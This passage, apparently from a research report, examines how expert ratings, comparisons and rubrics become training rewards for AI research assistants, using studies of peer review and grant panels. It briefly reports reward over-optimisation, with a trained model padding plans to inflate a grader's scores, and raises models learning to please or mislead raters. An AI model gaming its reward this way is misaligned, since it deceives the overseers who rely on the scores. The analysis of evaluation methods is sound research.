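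Reviewers agreed even less about feasibility. The correlation was 0.123, or 0.219 after correction, with an interval from −0.172 to 0.472, which includes zero. This is surprising because feasibility seems more like a question of fact than novelty does. Range restriction may partly explain it. Si and colleagues deliberately chose a kind of research that needs little computing hardware, so most of the ideas may have been about equally feasible.

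Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, asked experts to compare ideas instead of scoring them. They gave 24 AI systems the same titles and abstracts of earlier papers and had each system propose new research. Then 105 computer scientists compared pairs of proposals without knowing which systems had written them. To judge overall quality, they picked the idea they would rather invest time and resources in, called it a tie or said that both were bad.

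The experts cast more than 6,000 votes, and at least two of them judged the same pair in 3,888 comparisons. On overall quality they agreed 56.8% of the time, with ties counting as half a vote for each side. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for the same comparisons. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it also handles any number of raters and missing ratings.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. Chen and colleagues put the agreement expected from random guessing at 50.6%, which would make the chance-corrected figure

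(0.568 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.13

If the 56.8% agreement rate counts only exact matches, two experts voting at random would agree about 41% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance is 0.27. For an alpha of 0.61, the experts would have needed to agree on roughly 77% to 81% of comparisons.

Alpha can also count a tie and a vote for one proposal as partial agreement, but only 10.6% of the votes were ties. Even if every tie had been paired with a vote for one side, alpha would be no higher than about 0.39, unless the comparisons with several votes had far more ties than the rest. Both figures could be right if the alpha describes something other than individual votes, such as the experts' average ratings of each system.

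The 56.8% figure is safer. Average agreement was similar in smaller trials, at 53.9% in biology and 55.6% in physics, though each had only four experts. Even an alpha of 0.61 would fall short of the 0.67 that Caban recommends as a minimum for exploratory evaluations of AI systems. By the formula for pairs of works, 56.8% agreement corresponds to an ICC of about 0.21, similar to that of a single grant reviewer.

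Some of this agreement could come from a shared preference for longer proposals. When two systems had similar ratings, experts preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time. But two experts who had only this preference in common would agree on 50.7% of pairs, so length explains very little of the agreement. A model in training might still learn to write longer proposals.

The ranking of the 24 systems is stable, although individual votes are unreliable. When Chen and colleagues recalculated it 200 times with a random half of the experts, its rank correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.98. Each system took part in more than 400 comparisons, so most of the random variation cancelled out, and the systems differed a great deal in quality. But reinforcement learning on a single model would have to compare proposals from the same system, and experts would probably agree on those less than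 56.8% of the time.

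## Should experts give scores, compare pairs or follow a rubric?

An expert can score a piece of research, choose the better of two pieces, or check one piece against a list of criteria. The format affects how much of the experts' judgement the reward captures and how much of their disagreement ends up in it.

### Scores and harsh raters

NeurIPS organisers have corrected scores for harsh and lenient reviewers since at least 2005. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence did so with a model that splits each score into three parts:

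y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the score that reviewer j gives to paper i. The quality f_i is the part of the score that all of the paper's reviewers share. The bias b_j measures how lenient reviewer j is in general, and is negative for a harsh reviewer. The remainder ε_ij is reviewer j's particular opinion of paper i, which the model treats as noise.

Suppose two researchers rate five experiment plans:

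| Plan | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 55 | – |
| 5 | – | 65 |

On the three plans that both experts read, A's scores average 40 and B's average 60, so A seems to be 20 points harsher. A gave plan 4 a score of 55 and B gave plan 5 a score of 65, so plan 5 ranks higher on the raw scores. If we add 10 points to A's scores and subtract 10 from B's, plan 4 gets 65 and plan 5 gets 55, and plan 4 ranks higher.

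Correcting for reviewers' harshness could make little difference at NeurIPS. On the conference's ten-point scale, the variance was 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for bias and 1.27 for particular opinions. Bias made up less than 9% of the total, and removing all of it would raise quality's share only from 46% to 50%. Similarly, adjusting for harshness barely reduced disagreement in the Norwegian grant data.

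Bias is also hard to estimate, because a typical reviewer in 2014 scored only about four papers. The model allows for this by attributing part of any gap between reviewers to chance. If harshness in the example varied as little, relative to the raters' particular opinions, as it did at NeurIPS, the model would attribute only about 36% of the 20-point gap to harshness. Plan 4 would gain about 7 points on plan 5 but still be behind. John Langford, the program chair of ICML 2012, reported that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful".

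### Do scores tell us more than rankings?

The model also assumes that a harsh rater is equally harsh about everything. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, instead assume only that each rater gives better work a higher score, so one person's 3 could be worth another's 9. Many researchers believed that only the rankings were useful in this situation.

Wang and Shah's simplest case has two plans and two raters, each of whom scores one plan chosen at random. The rankings are empty, since nobody has seen both plans. Suppose the harsh rater would give the better plan 40 and the worse one 30, while the lenient rater would give them 80 and 70. The lenient rater's plan always gets the higher score, so choosing the higher score is right only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can beat a coin toss for every possible pair of raters, but that a partly random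 rule can. It chooses the plan with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(gap)) / 2

where w is a function that increases with the gap between the scores and stays between 0 and 1, such as gap / (1 + gap).

The rule works because the gap between the two scores is larger when the plan with the higher score is the better one. If the lenient rater scores the better plan, it gets 80 and the other plan gets 30, a gap of 50. If the harsh rater scores the better plan, it gets 40 and the other gets 70, a gap of 30. With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule chooses the better plan 52.6% of the time.

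Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many works, where a similar rule beats every method that uses only rankings. Scores therefore contain information that rankings lose, even if nobody knows how the raters use the scale. But the gain is small, and the rule does badly when raters are well calibrated. In a simulation with two accurate raters, the version that coped best with a biased rater made only about 25% fewer errors than a coin toss, whereas choosing the higher score would have made none. For training, it is simpler to have one rater score the whole group.

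### Turning comparisons into a reward

Comparing two works avoids the scale altogether. The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each work has a hidden quality w and that the probability of an expert preferring work i to work j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_i − w_j))

Works of equal quality each win half the time, and a work that is 1 unit better wins 73% of the time. We run the formula backwards to estimate quality from the experts' choices. If experts prefer plan A to plan B 75% of the time, A is ahead by ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. If they prefer B to C 60% of the time, B is ahead by 0.41. A is then 1.50 ahead of C, so the model predicts that experts would prefer A to C 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

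The qualities can serve as rewards. Centred on zero, they are 0.87 for A, −0.23 for B and −0.64 for C. To score plans that no expert has seen, developers can train a reward model that takes a plan and outputs its w. Training adjusts the model to maximise the probability it assigns to the experts' choices.

This method doesn't show whether any of the plans is good. Adding 10 to every w leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so three excellent plans could get the same rewards as three useless ones. That wouldn't affect Ye and Benton's loop, but it would matter to a developer deciding whether any plan is worth funding.

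A comparison also doesn't record whether an expert finds A slightly better than B or far better. The model infers the gap in quality from how often experts choose A, so a minor improvement that everybody notices can get a larger gap than a major one that divides the experts. If every expert prefers A, the best-fitting gap is infinite. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) therefore limits how large a quality value can be.

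Comparing every plan with the same reference plan would help to estimate how good each plan is. Shah and colleagues show that this design is among the most efficient, while comparing works in a chain (A with B, B with C and so on) is among the least. If experts already know how good the reference is, they can also use it as a fixed point for judging the others.

In *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge compares a new research idea with many similar ones from a collection of 11,164 conference papers that already have reviewer scores. The idea's score, on a scale from 0 to 5, rises after each comparison if the idea did better than expected and falls if it did worse, until the score settles. In a test on 269 pairs of papers, GPT-5 chose the paper with the higher reviewer rating 82% of the time, though some of the papers may have been in its training data. The idea's score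 is also only as reliable as the conference scores it is based on.

### Are comparisons quicker and more reliable?

Shah and colleagues tested both formats in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 workers to give scores or compare pairs. They turned the scores into comparisons to see which format gave more wrong answers. Two of the tasks, judging product tag-lines and search results, had no right answer, so for these they measured error by how often workers disagreed.

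| Task | Error with pairs | Error with scores | Time with pairs | Time with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
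| Product tag-lines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing pairs was faster than scoring in every task, by 27% to 56%, and produced fewer errors in all but one. Shah and colleagues also prove that the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate for both formats as judgements accumulate. The better choice therefore depends mainly on how noisy a single judgement is in each format.

These results probably overstate the advantage of comparing pairs when experts judge research. The differences in error were biggest for circles and piano notes, which people can take in at once. There was almost no difference for spelling and tag-lines, the two tasks that required reading text. Tag-lines are the closest to research ideas, since workers had to judge originality and clarity, and scoring did slightly better on them.

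The time savings may not carry over either, because most of the work in judging research is reading it. An expert who scores eight plans ranks all 28 possible pairs, while one who reads the same eight plans as four separate pairs produces only four comparisons. Comparisons make more sense for short pieces, or when the expert is comparing against a familiar reference.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

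A rubric lists the criteria that a good piece of work should meet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn it into a reward with a weighted checklist. For each criterion an AI judge decides whether the output meets it (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w_1·c_1 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Their weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. Take a plan for an experiment on making a model more honest:

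| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the method with a baseline | 1.0 | Yes |
| Tests honesty on questions that were not in the training data | 1.0 | No |
| Stays within the budget | 0.7 | Yes |
| Proposes a follow-up experiment | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids using the trained model as its own judge | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, which is high for an experiment that couldn't show whether the model had become honest or had just memorised the answers. In a weighted sum, minor merits can make up for a fatal flaw. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when they gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score from 1 to 10.

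In a test on medical questions, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 35.9% after training on overall scores that a judge gave using a rubric, compared with 23.9% after training on scores the judge gave without one. The test graded answers with rubrics written by physicians, which favours the method. But in a separate experiment, rubric training also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms. Rubrics that an AI wrote from a reference answer worked about as well as the physicians' (35.9% against 34.8%), but the score fell to 32.0% when the AI wrote them without the reference answer.

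Rubrics can also supplement automated tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes mathematics training in which a rubric penalises faulty reasoning even when the final answer is correct.

### Training a model to write research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, applied the method to research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan. This gave 6,872 training goals in machine learning. The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, received only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words.

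A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B then graded the plan against the criteria. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and not wasting effort. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus a penalty for plans that were too long. The same model could write and grade the plans because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one without seeing the list.

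After about 120 training steps, the plans showed signs of over-optimisation. The grader's scores kept rising but began to diverge from the scores given by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the version of the plan-writing model from step 100.

The human evaluation used 25 machine learning experts. For each of 100 goals, three of them compared a plan the model wrote before training with one it wrote after. They had 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its average score was 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31 before training.

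The experts also compared the plans on separate criteria. The trained model won 77% of comparisons on meeting the goal's requirements and 73% on soundness. But it won only 44% on clarity about how to carry out the plan and 36% on feasibility, so training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated.

Three AI judges (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) also compared plans from before and after training, and their agreement beyond chance was low. The kappa between two judges ranged from 0.01 to 0.27 for overall preference and never exceeded 0.30 on the separate criteria. Kappa was low partly because the trained models won most comparisons, which makes agreement by chance more likely. For the 30B model's machine learning plans, Gemini and GPT-5 made the same choice 76% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.09.

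### Does a rubric buy agreement by leaving things out?

Checklists can make raters agree by removing the questions they would disagree on. This can exclude the judgement that makes experts worth asking, since an expert may sense that a plan is a dead end without being able to say which criterion it fails.

The results of Goel and colleagues partly support this objection. When the AI judges checked plans against the criteria, their kappa rose to between 0.37 and 0.42, though the comparison is imperfect because these plans came from many models of very different quality, which tends to raise kappa. The judges agreed much more on what a plan contained than on how good it was. Kappa was about 0.6 on whether a plan addressed everything in a criterion, but only 0.20 to 0.35 on whether it had overlooked flaws or a well-justified rationale.

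More agreement among the AI judges also didn't mean more agreement with experts. The kappa between each AI judge and the experts' majority verdict was only 0.10 to 0.25 on whether a plan met a criterion. The experts were more lenient, and when they said a plan met a criterion, the AI judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. GPT-5's kappa with the experts' majority was 0.44 on overall preference, which uses no checklist, but Claude's was only 0.08.

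However, the objection can't explain why the experts chose the trained model's plan 70% of the time, because they made their overall judgements before they saw the criteria. They also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. So the rubrics captured much of what the experts wanted, even if they left some of it out.

Including a criterion in the guidelines doesn't help if the grader can't apply it. The guidelines covered cost and effort, so the added complexity wasn't simply due to an omission. But the grader judged both badly, and kept raising its score for efficiency while Claude's score fell.

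Finding a source for the criteria is a harder problem for alignment research. Goel and colleagues took theirs from finished papers, whose authors already knew which approach had worked. A new alignment question has no such paper, and criteria from an older paper may penalise a better approach.

### Ideas, plans, papers and arguments

For research ideas, comparisons are probably best, because ideas are short enough to read side by side and have few details to check. Comparing each idea with a familiar reference would reduce the reading and show whether the idea is any good. Chen and colleagues' option of calling both ideas bad also helps show when neither is good.

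A rubric can check whether a plan meets requirements such as a baseline, a suitable measure and a realistic budget. A plan may meet them all and still not be worth running, so the expert should also give an overall score. The developer should then test whether the rubric results predict that score, rather than add the two together. A plan that fails an essential criterion shouldn't be able to make up for it on other criteria.

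Comparing pairs of papers is impractical because papers take so long to read. Scoring each paper makes better use of the time spent reading, and if several raters score some of the same papers, the developer can at least look for large differences in how harshly they score. A rubric can cover what a paper must report, and checking the code and data can settle some questions that would otherwise need an opinion.

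All three formats work worst for conceptual arguments. If an expert compares two arguments that both fail, one still wins and gets the reward. An expert can use a rubric to check whether an argument states its assumptions and answers known objections, but a model can learn to do both in an argument that is wrong. It seems better for the expert to score each argument separately and name the step that fails, if there is one. Another expert can then check whether that step fails, and the written criticism can serve as training data.

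## Should raters judge alone or discuss the work first?

Whichever format the experts use, the developer has to decide whether they see one another's opinions before settling on a score. The case for keeping them apart is that separate errors tend to cancel. If V is the variance of one rater's error and ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors, the average of n ratings has an error variance of

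V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If a single rater's error variance V is 200, averaging three raters with unrelated errors (ρ = 0) cuts the variance to 67. If the raters influence one another so that ρ is 0.5, the variance of their average is 133, and adding more raters could not bring it below 100.

The case for discussion is that averaging gives a rater who has found a serious flaw no more weight than raters who missed it. Suppose two raters give 70 and 75 to a plan for testing whether a model is honest, and a third gives it 20 because she noticed that the test questions are also in the training data. The average is 55, but the experiment can't work as written, and the other two would probably agree if she told them. At NeurIPS 2021, where two committees reviewed some of the same papers, one committee sometimes found an incorrect proof that the other had missed.

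Discussion works well for spotting faults that other raters can check once someone points them out. Separate judgement is better for questions such as how promising an idea is, where there is little to check and raters in a discussion may simply follow the most persuasive speaker. Rating an experiment plan involves both kinds of task.

### What happens in grant panels

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) distributes most of its research money through panels of scientists who meet to discuss applications. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (*Your comments are meaner than your score*, 2017) recruited 42 reviewers for four mock panels, which drew on the same pool of 25 real cancer research applications. Three members of a panel read each application closely and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then met and discussed the better-scoring half. The three reviewers announced their final scores,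 and the other members scored privately.

Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, both among the members of a panel and between panels:

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers before the meeting, all applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers before the meeting, discussed applications only | −0.224 | −0.012 |
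| Assigned reviewers after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

The first row shows the benefit of separate judgement. One reviewer's score had a reliability of only 0.090, but averaging three reviewers should raise it to

3 × 0.090 / (1 + 2 × 0.090) ≈ 0.229

by the Spearman–Brown formula. This is almost exactly how closely the panels agreed before anyone had talked.

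Discussion greatly increased agreement within panels. Some of the increase was due to the rules, because members were expected to say so if they wanted to score outside the range the three reviewers had announced. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019) note in *Laughter and the Chair* that members anchor their scores to the ones they hear.

Pier and colleagues conclude that different panels agreed less after discussion. Their measure of agreement between panels fell from 0.231 to −0.052, but the first figure covers all the applications and the second only those that the panels discussed. On the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was near zero both before and after. The gap between panels' average scores did widen, from 0.71 to 1.31 points, on the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. But a panel discussed an application only if its own early scores were good,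 so the early averages were bound to be close together. It is safer to conclude that discussion made each panel look far more reliable without bringing it any closer to the others.

For example, two panels gave the same application an average of 3.0 before their meetings. In one panel, the three reviewers were about to settle on a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, and all three changed it to a 5. In the other, the average stayed at 3.0.

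Other studies also found little benefit from discussion. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels that reviewed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. According to Pier and colleagues, discussion did not make the reviewers' evaluations more reliable. In *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications*, Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio (2007) studied fellowship committees in which two members scored each proposal against a detailed guide before the whole committee discussed and rated it. They found that the discussion and the committee's ratings made the process no fairer or more effective than the two members' scores alone. In a study of medical care by Hofer and colleagues (2000), discussing a case made paired reviewers agree more with each other but no more with reviewers from other pairs.

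*Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that panel discussion moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. These figures don't measure whether the changes were improvements.

### How other people's scores move an expert

Experts may change their scores without hearing any argument. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real competition for short proposals on using computation to solve health problems. They had 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools score 47 proposals online from 1 to 8. They then showed most reviewers a range of scores, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The experimenters made up these scores, always setting them above or below the reviewer's own.

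Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these reviews, usually by one point, and all but one of the changes were towards the fake scores. In the control group, reviewers saw only their own scores again, and none changed them. The effect was the same whether the fake scores supposedly came from the reviewer's own discipline or another one.

Moving towards the scores was reasonable if the reviewers believed that several colleagues disagreed with them. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that, under a standard statistical model, nearly all of the reviewers should have moved. But the scores were random and contained no information about the proposals, so the revised scores were partly random too.

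Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men with similar careers, and the most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 24 points less often than the rest. Averaging the revised scores therefore gives extra weight to men and highly cited researchers, even when nobody knows who the other raters are. There is little sign that they deserved the extra weight, since men's initial scores were about as far from the other reviewers' average as women's, and citations had almost no relation to that distance.

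Reviewers may be influenced more by lower scores than by higher ones. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) pooled this experiment with a second one on 50 proposals about microbes and human health, with awards of up to $50,000. Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points relative to reviewers who saw similar scores, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. This could favour safe proposals over unusual ones.

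Much of that gap comes from the ends of the scale, where reviewers who had given very high scores could see only lower ones, and reviewers who had given very low scores could see only higher ones. Among reviewers who gave middling scores, the cut was 0.63 points and the rise was 0.56. With other statistical controls, the gap in this group ranged from 0.05 to 0.40 points, so a small difference is likely but its size is uncertain.

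In the second experiment, reviewers also explained their decisions. When they had seen lower scores, 85% of their comments were about the merits of the proposal, compared with 62% when they had seen scores like their own. One reviewer lowered a score from 5 to 3 after seeing fake scores of 1–3, and wrote that the applicants hadn't explained how they would control for a confounding factor. This objection may be correct even though the scores that prompted it were invented. Another expert could check the objection by rereading the proposal, but couldn't check a score of 3 on its own.

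### Does the first speaker sway the rest?

Laboratory studies have found that the first proposal in a discussion can pull a group towards it, an effect known as herding. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested for it at ICML 2020. They chose 1,544 papers that looked borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. For a random half, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and the most negative to contribute later. For the rest, they reversed the order.

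The requests worked, since reviewers who opened the discussion had given an average initial score of 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. But the conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. Herding would have made the first group's rate higher, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

This is encouraging for discussion, though the trial tested only the effect of who speaks first. The reviewers had already written their own reviews and could read everyone else's, which may have made them harder to sway. The trial also had no comparison group without discussion, so it can't show whether discussion improved the decisions.

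The spread of reviewers' scores for a paper fell by about a fifth after discussion, while the average score across all papers rose by only 0.01. Individual papers' scores may have gone up or down, but on the whole reviewers converged on the average of their initial scores, which the organisers could have calculated without any discussion.

### False confidence in a reward model

Three experts who reach the same view separately provide three pieces of evidence. If they agree only after talking, they may provide just one, because two of them may have adopted the third's view. Scores converge in the same way whether the group is right or wrong, so a developer needs evidence from outside the group to tell which, such as a second group's ratings or the results of the experiment.

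Suppose three raters give a plan scores of 30, 50 and 70, then discuss it and change their scores to 48, 50 and 52. The average is still 50, so a reward model trained only on averages would learn the same thing from either set of scores. But a developer might reasonably give more weight in training to plans on which the raters agree. If the weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the scores, the plan counts 100 times as much after the discussion, because the variance falls from 400 to 4, even though the raters may have learned nothing new about the plan.

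Comparisons have the same problem. If two of three experts prefer plan A to plan B, the Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.69 higher than B. If those two persuade the third during discussion, the estimated gap has no upper limit.

The developer could also hire too few raters. Within Pier and colleagues' panels, alpha after discussion was 0.665, so a developer with one panel might conclude that it is nearly enough. Agreement between panels was about zero, which suggests that one panel is not enough, but a developer with only one panel can't measure this.

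### Scoring twice

A compromise is to have raters share what they have noticed while keeping a record of what each of them thought beforehand:

1. Each rater reads the work alone and records a score, a level of confidence and the main reasons. Nobody can change this score later.
2. The raters exchange their written reasons, without names or scores. Each reason should be specific enough to check, such as "the test questions are also in the training data". The developer could include an AI's review at this point.
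3. Each rater checks the others' claims against the work and privately enters a second score, with a note on what changed their mind. They are free to repeat the first score.
4. The developer keeps both scores and the notes.

In the honesty plan example, the scores of 70, 75 and 20 might become 25, 30 and 20, with two notes that name the same fault. The second average, 25, would then be the better reward. If the third rater had given 20 because she found the topic dull, the others would have nothing to check, and the developer should use the first average of 55 even if the others had lowered their scores slightly. A sensible default is to use the first scores unless the raters have confirmed a fault that explains the change.

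The developer should calculate reliability from the first scores only. For some works, it would also help to have two groups that never communicate rate them, since only this can show whether a second group would reach the same view. Pier and colleagues suggest giving every panel a few standard applications as a benchmark, and a fixed set of plans could serve the same purpose.

Conferences such as ICML already follow part of this procedure by having reviewers submit initial scores before they see the other reviews. None of the experiments above tested exchanging reasons without scores, so the argument for it is an inference from how easily scores alone move people. Conceptual arguments are the hardest case, because raters may be unable to agree on whether an objection is correct, and a confident rater could still persuade the others in writing.

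Discussion also takes time that experts could spend on more ratings. Pier and colleagues' panels spent about 15 minutes on each application, or three hours of expert time for 12 people, on top of the reading. By the Spearman–Brown formula, using six separate reviewers instead of three would have raised the reliability of their average from 0.23 to 0.37. It is probably best to hold the second round only when the first scores are far apart or a rater reports a serious fault.

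### Discussion of AI-written research

Most of this evidence is about work written by people, but in Baig and colleagues' study, alignment researchers discussed AI-written proposals in pairs. Afterwards they agreed more with each other and with people outside the pair. This is more hopeful than the grant panel results. But the agreement after discussion covers only strongly confident preferences, so part of the rise may come from leaving out the close calls.

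No experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters of AI-written research to judge alone or discuss it first, or to have trained reward models on both kinds of score and compared the results. It is unclear how well discussion works when training has taught a model to please its raters. Raters who discuss a plan might catch a fault that each would have missed alone. But if the plan is persuasive enough to mislead them all in the same way, discussion would only make them more certain. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in AI-written plans and counting how many each method catches.

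## Does averaging ratings penalise new and contested research?

The usual way to combine several experts' scores into one reward is to take the mean. Most research funders do the same, and scientists have long complained that this favours safe work. The complaint combines the claim that experts give novel work lower scores with the claim that the mean holds back work that divides experts, even if some of them think it is excellent. A different formula for combining scores can help a plan that two experts love and two dislike, but not one that all four dislike.

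### How the mean treats a split

Suppose four experts rate two experiment plans from 1 to 9. All four give the first plan a 6, and they give the second 9, 9, 3 and 2. The means are 6 and 5.75, so the plan that no expert rated highly ranks first. If we average only the two highest scores, the plans get 6 and 9, and the order reverses.

The mean doesn't penalise disagreement itself, since scores of 9, 9, 4 and 2 tie with four 6s. But it gives no extra credit for strong support, and if the bar is high, one opponent can be enough to block a plan. For example, if a funder requires a mean of at least 7.5, a plan rated 9, 9, 9 and 2 falls short with a mean of 7.25.

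Ye and Benton's training loop would also slightly penalise the contested plan. If the other seven plans in its group each get four 6s, its advantage is −0.22, compared with +2.6 if the reward is the mean of the top two scores.

Whether the mean is a mistake depends on why the raters differ. If every score is the plan's quality plus a random error, and the errors follow the same bell curve for every plan, the mean contains all the information the scores hold about quality. The contested plan is then probably slightly worse than the other one. But the raters may disagree about a question that has an answer, such as whether a new method will work. In that case, the scores suggest roughly even chances that the plan is excellent or useless.

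If excellent plans are worth far more than decent ones, it makes more sense to convert each score to a value before averaging. Suppose each extra point doubles a plan's value. If a 6 is worth 1 unit, then a 9 is worth 8 and a 2 or 3 is worth almost nothing. The contested plan is worth about 4 units on average, four times as much as the safe one.

This argument applies to research ideas but not to safety assessments. A bad idea wastes only the time and money spent testing it, whereas acting on a wrong safety assessment could be disastrous, so one rater's objection to an assessment may deserve more weight than the others' praise.

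### Do experts give novel work lower scores?

The best evidence that averaging ratings penalises new and contested research comes from a grant competition at a medical school. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, had 142 faculty members rate 150 short proposals for research on endocrine diseases. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, working alone and without knowing who had written them. A librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

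The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones, after adjusting for features such as length and the author's publication record. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty. The effect looks smaller in an earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), where a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of this drop.

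Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, but they couldn't randomise how novel the proposals were. They think the evaluators misjudged novel proposals because those proposals went beyond what the evaluators knew. However, nobody measured how good the proposals were, so the evaluators may have been right that very novel research is less likely to succeed.

The evaluators' scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than their scores for the others, so they broadly agreed to mark the novel ones down. Averaging only the top two scores would still have penalised these proposals.

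Other evidence for a bias is less direct. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) analysed more than a million articles from 2001 and found that those with new combinations of prior knowledge took longer to gain recognition. These articles also appeared in journals with lower-than-expected impact factors, which measure how often other articles cite a journal. But citations and journals are not expert scores, and authors may have chosen to send novel work to less prominent journals.

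A well-known study of rejected papers is weaker evidence against averaging ratings than it seems. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. The accepted papers received more citations on average, but the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, they rejected 12 of the 14 before peer review, so reviewers' ratings did not affect those decisions.

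StatsGuy's blog post *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* points out that the journals accepted only 6.2% of submissions, so choosing papers at random would have rejected all 14 about 40% of the time. If we count only the 819 papers that were eventually published, the chance is about 33%. The result suggests that editors may be no better than a lottery at spotting the most cited papers, but it doesn't show that they are biased against such papers. Highly cited papers also aren't necessarily novel.

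The strongest evidence against a penalty for novelty comes from journals. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, analysed more than 27,000 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that researchers rarely cite together. Journals accepted papers in the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than papers in the least novel fifth, compared with an average acceptance rate of 32%. The journals favoured conventional papers even more, by 19.9 points. Papers that were both novel and conventional, with mostly typical references and a few unusual ones, generally did best.

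Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. Reviewers' recommendations were barely related to novelty across the pooled journals, though physics reviewers slightly favoured novel papers. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. A reward based only on reviewers' scores would therefore miss most of this preference. Reviewers also disagreed no more about novel papers than about others, as in the medical school competition.

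Some of the preference for novelty could be due to missing data. Teplitskiy and colleagues could only measure novelty for papers they found in published form, and about half of the papers that the journal *Cell* rejected are missing from the analysis. If novel papers were less likely to be published elsewhere after a rejection, the remaining sample would overstate journals' preference for novelty. But the pattern also held in a smaller set of *Cell* papers for which the researchers had the original manuscripts.

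### Why the results differ

The medical evaluators read proposals, whereas the journal reviewers read finished papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues think this could explain much of the difference, based on a model by Gross and Bergstrom. In the model, scientists value results that change their minds, and a result can only do this if they doubted it beforehand. Reviewers therefore have good reason to be sceptical of a proposal for such a project, and no data yet to persuade them. Once the data exist, the same reviewers may be impressed, so they could reject a novel proposal and later accept the resulting paper without being biased.

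Studies also define novelty differently. A pair of keywords that has never appeared in the literature is more extreme than a pair of journals that researchers rarely cite together, and the medical evaluators penalised mainly the most extreme proposals. The treatment of novelty also varies by field and journal. *Cell* accepted conventional papers less often than unconventional ones, whereas most of the other journals favoured conventional papers.

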